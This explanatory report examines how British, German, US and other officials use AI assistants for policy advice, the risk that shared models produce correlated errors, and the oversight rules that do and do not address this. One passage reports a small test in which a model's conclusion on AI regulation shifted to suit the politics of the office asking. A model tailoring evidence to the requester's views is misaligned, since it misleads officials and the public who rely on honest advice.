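Britain has some of the best-documented government use of AI. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup* that text written by a language model has entered an act of parliament, and that officials who knew of it in April 2025 decided not to make it public. Dunn writes in *AI's silent coup* that the investigation drew on dozens of interviews with ministers, officials, advisers and others. AI-written text in an act doesn't show that AI chose the policy, since a drafter may have wanted help only with the wording.

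Most British officials appear to get one main assistant from their department. The government's own tool, Redbox, had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, who sent about 30,000 messages a week. AlgorithmWatch reports that the government was winding it down by October, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. The Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice had arranged ChatGPT for 2,500 staff. Microsoft reports that more than 20,000 civil servants took part in a trial of Copilot and that it saved them 26 minutes a day, but time saved does not measure the quality of the advice. *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026) found that use also varies a lot from place to place.

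If everyone in a department uses the same assistant, a colleague's second opinion may come from the same model as the first. Different contracts in different departments offer some protection against this, although the variety seems unplanned.

Public descriptions of the US platforms USAi and GenAI.mil don't show how often federal staff ask several models the same question, or whether anyone treats matching answers as confirmation.

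Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends an hour or two a day with AI chatbots, Claude in particular. He gives it loose thoughts, asks for structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Both statements may be technically true if the ministry counts thinking aloud as private, but that distinction could leave a great deal of AI advice undisclosed. In Britain, New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. The seven prompts included a question about why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government later rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

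A few governments have given AI a place at cabinet level, at least in name. Albania calls its system Diella an "AI minister", but it handles public procurement, not general advice. The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of its cabinet in January 2026. Outsiders can't learn from such titles how many models a system uses or whether ministers ever overrule it.

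None of these accounts describes an official who asked several AI systems the same question and relied on their agreement. This practice may be rare in government, or it may be common but unrecorded.

### What rules and guidance require

AlgorithmWatch reviewed guidance from the British, German and Swiss governments and from EU institutions. It found that the documents often call for human oversight but explain little about what the overseer should do. Britain's AI Playbook tells officials to review and validate AI outputs. Germany's federal guidelines call for traceable results and encourage officials to try several prompts. Switzerland's competence network for AI says officials must always be able to justify decisions they base on generative AI. Documents from the European Commission, the EU's Court of Justice and its data protection supervisor call for oversight in similarly general terms.

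AlgorithmWatch describes no rule in any of these places that requires a second model, a test for correlated errors or a record of disagreement between AI systems.

Some guidance advises officials to add context to their prompts, such as the name of the minister who will read the briefing, which may make agreement between systems less informative. In one of AlgorithmWatch's small tests, a model's answer was that the evidence favoured strong AI regulation when the request came from a centre-left politician's office, and the opposite when it came from a centre-right office. Each request also stated that office's worries, and the effect did not appear every time. Still, an official who named the same minister in prompts to five systems could push all five answers in the same direction.

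Several rules elsewhere do require or recommend some kind of independent check:

- **United States.** In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to have high-impact AI uses reviewed by someone who had not developed the system.
- **Canada.** The 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making required experts to review systems above the lowest level of impact. It covers administrative decisions about particular people or businesses, so a briefing on maternity policy would fall outside it.
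- **European Union.** Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, the AI Act will require two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it.
- **Singapore.** A voluntary framework for generative AI, published in 2024, recommends testing by third parties.
- **Banking.** Guidance on models from the US Federal Reserve and a fellow regulator in 2011 asked banks for independent validation. It also suggested comparing a model with alternatives, and warned that shared data or assumptions could affect several models at once.

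The banking guidance comes closest to what the ministry needs, because it alone treats shared weaknesses among models as a risk to manage. But it was written for credit and trading models and sets no test for how often they fail together. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, warned in 2024 that wide use of the same AI models could make markets move together, but its warning does not require any measurement. None of the five provisions calls for a record of disagreement among AI advisers.

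Individual review could not detect convergence even if everyone did it well. If officials in ten regions each checked a chatbot's case for closing small maternity units and found it reasonable, only someone who compared all ten answers would notice that they were identical. AlgorithmWatch argues that safeguards must therefore compare AI use across users. A department that pays for a shared assistant may be able to do this from its logs, provided it protects staff privacy.

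Tennison (2026) reports in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* that British departments must publish information about the algorithms they use. The public can learn from these records that a tool exists, but not what officials asked it. Tennison, who chairs the panel, also reports that language models are hard to evaluate when public bodies lack collections of questions with good answers. An audit of shared errors needs the same kind of collection. The panel is advisory and cannot certify that any public body is using AI responsibly.

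### Why few recorded failures prove little

No public inquiry in these accounts has traced a bad decision to several AI systems making the same mistake. This is reassuring only to the extent that someone would probably have noticed such a case.

Suppose a department has taken hundreds of decisions with AI advice, and a minister thinks it equally likely that shared AI errors spoiled none of them or ten. To trace a spoiled decision to its cause, an investigator needs the prompts, the answers and evidence of what went wrong, which may take years to emerge. If each spoiled decision has a 2% chance of being traced, the chance that all ten stay hidden is

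0.98¹⁰ = 82%.

A clean record is therefore almost as likely after ten failures as after none, so it should raise the minister's confidence that there were none only from 50% to 55%. If the department kept its prompts and answers and reviewed decisions later, giving each failure a 50% chance of being traced, all ten would stay hidden less than once in 1,000 times. A clean record would then be strong evidence that the advice had been sound.
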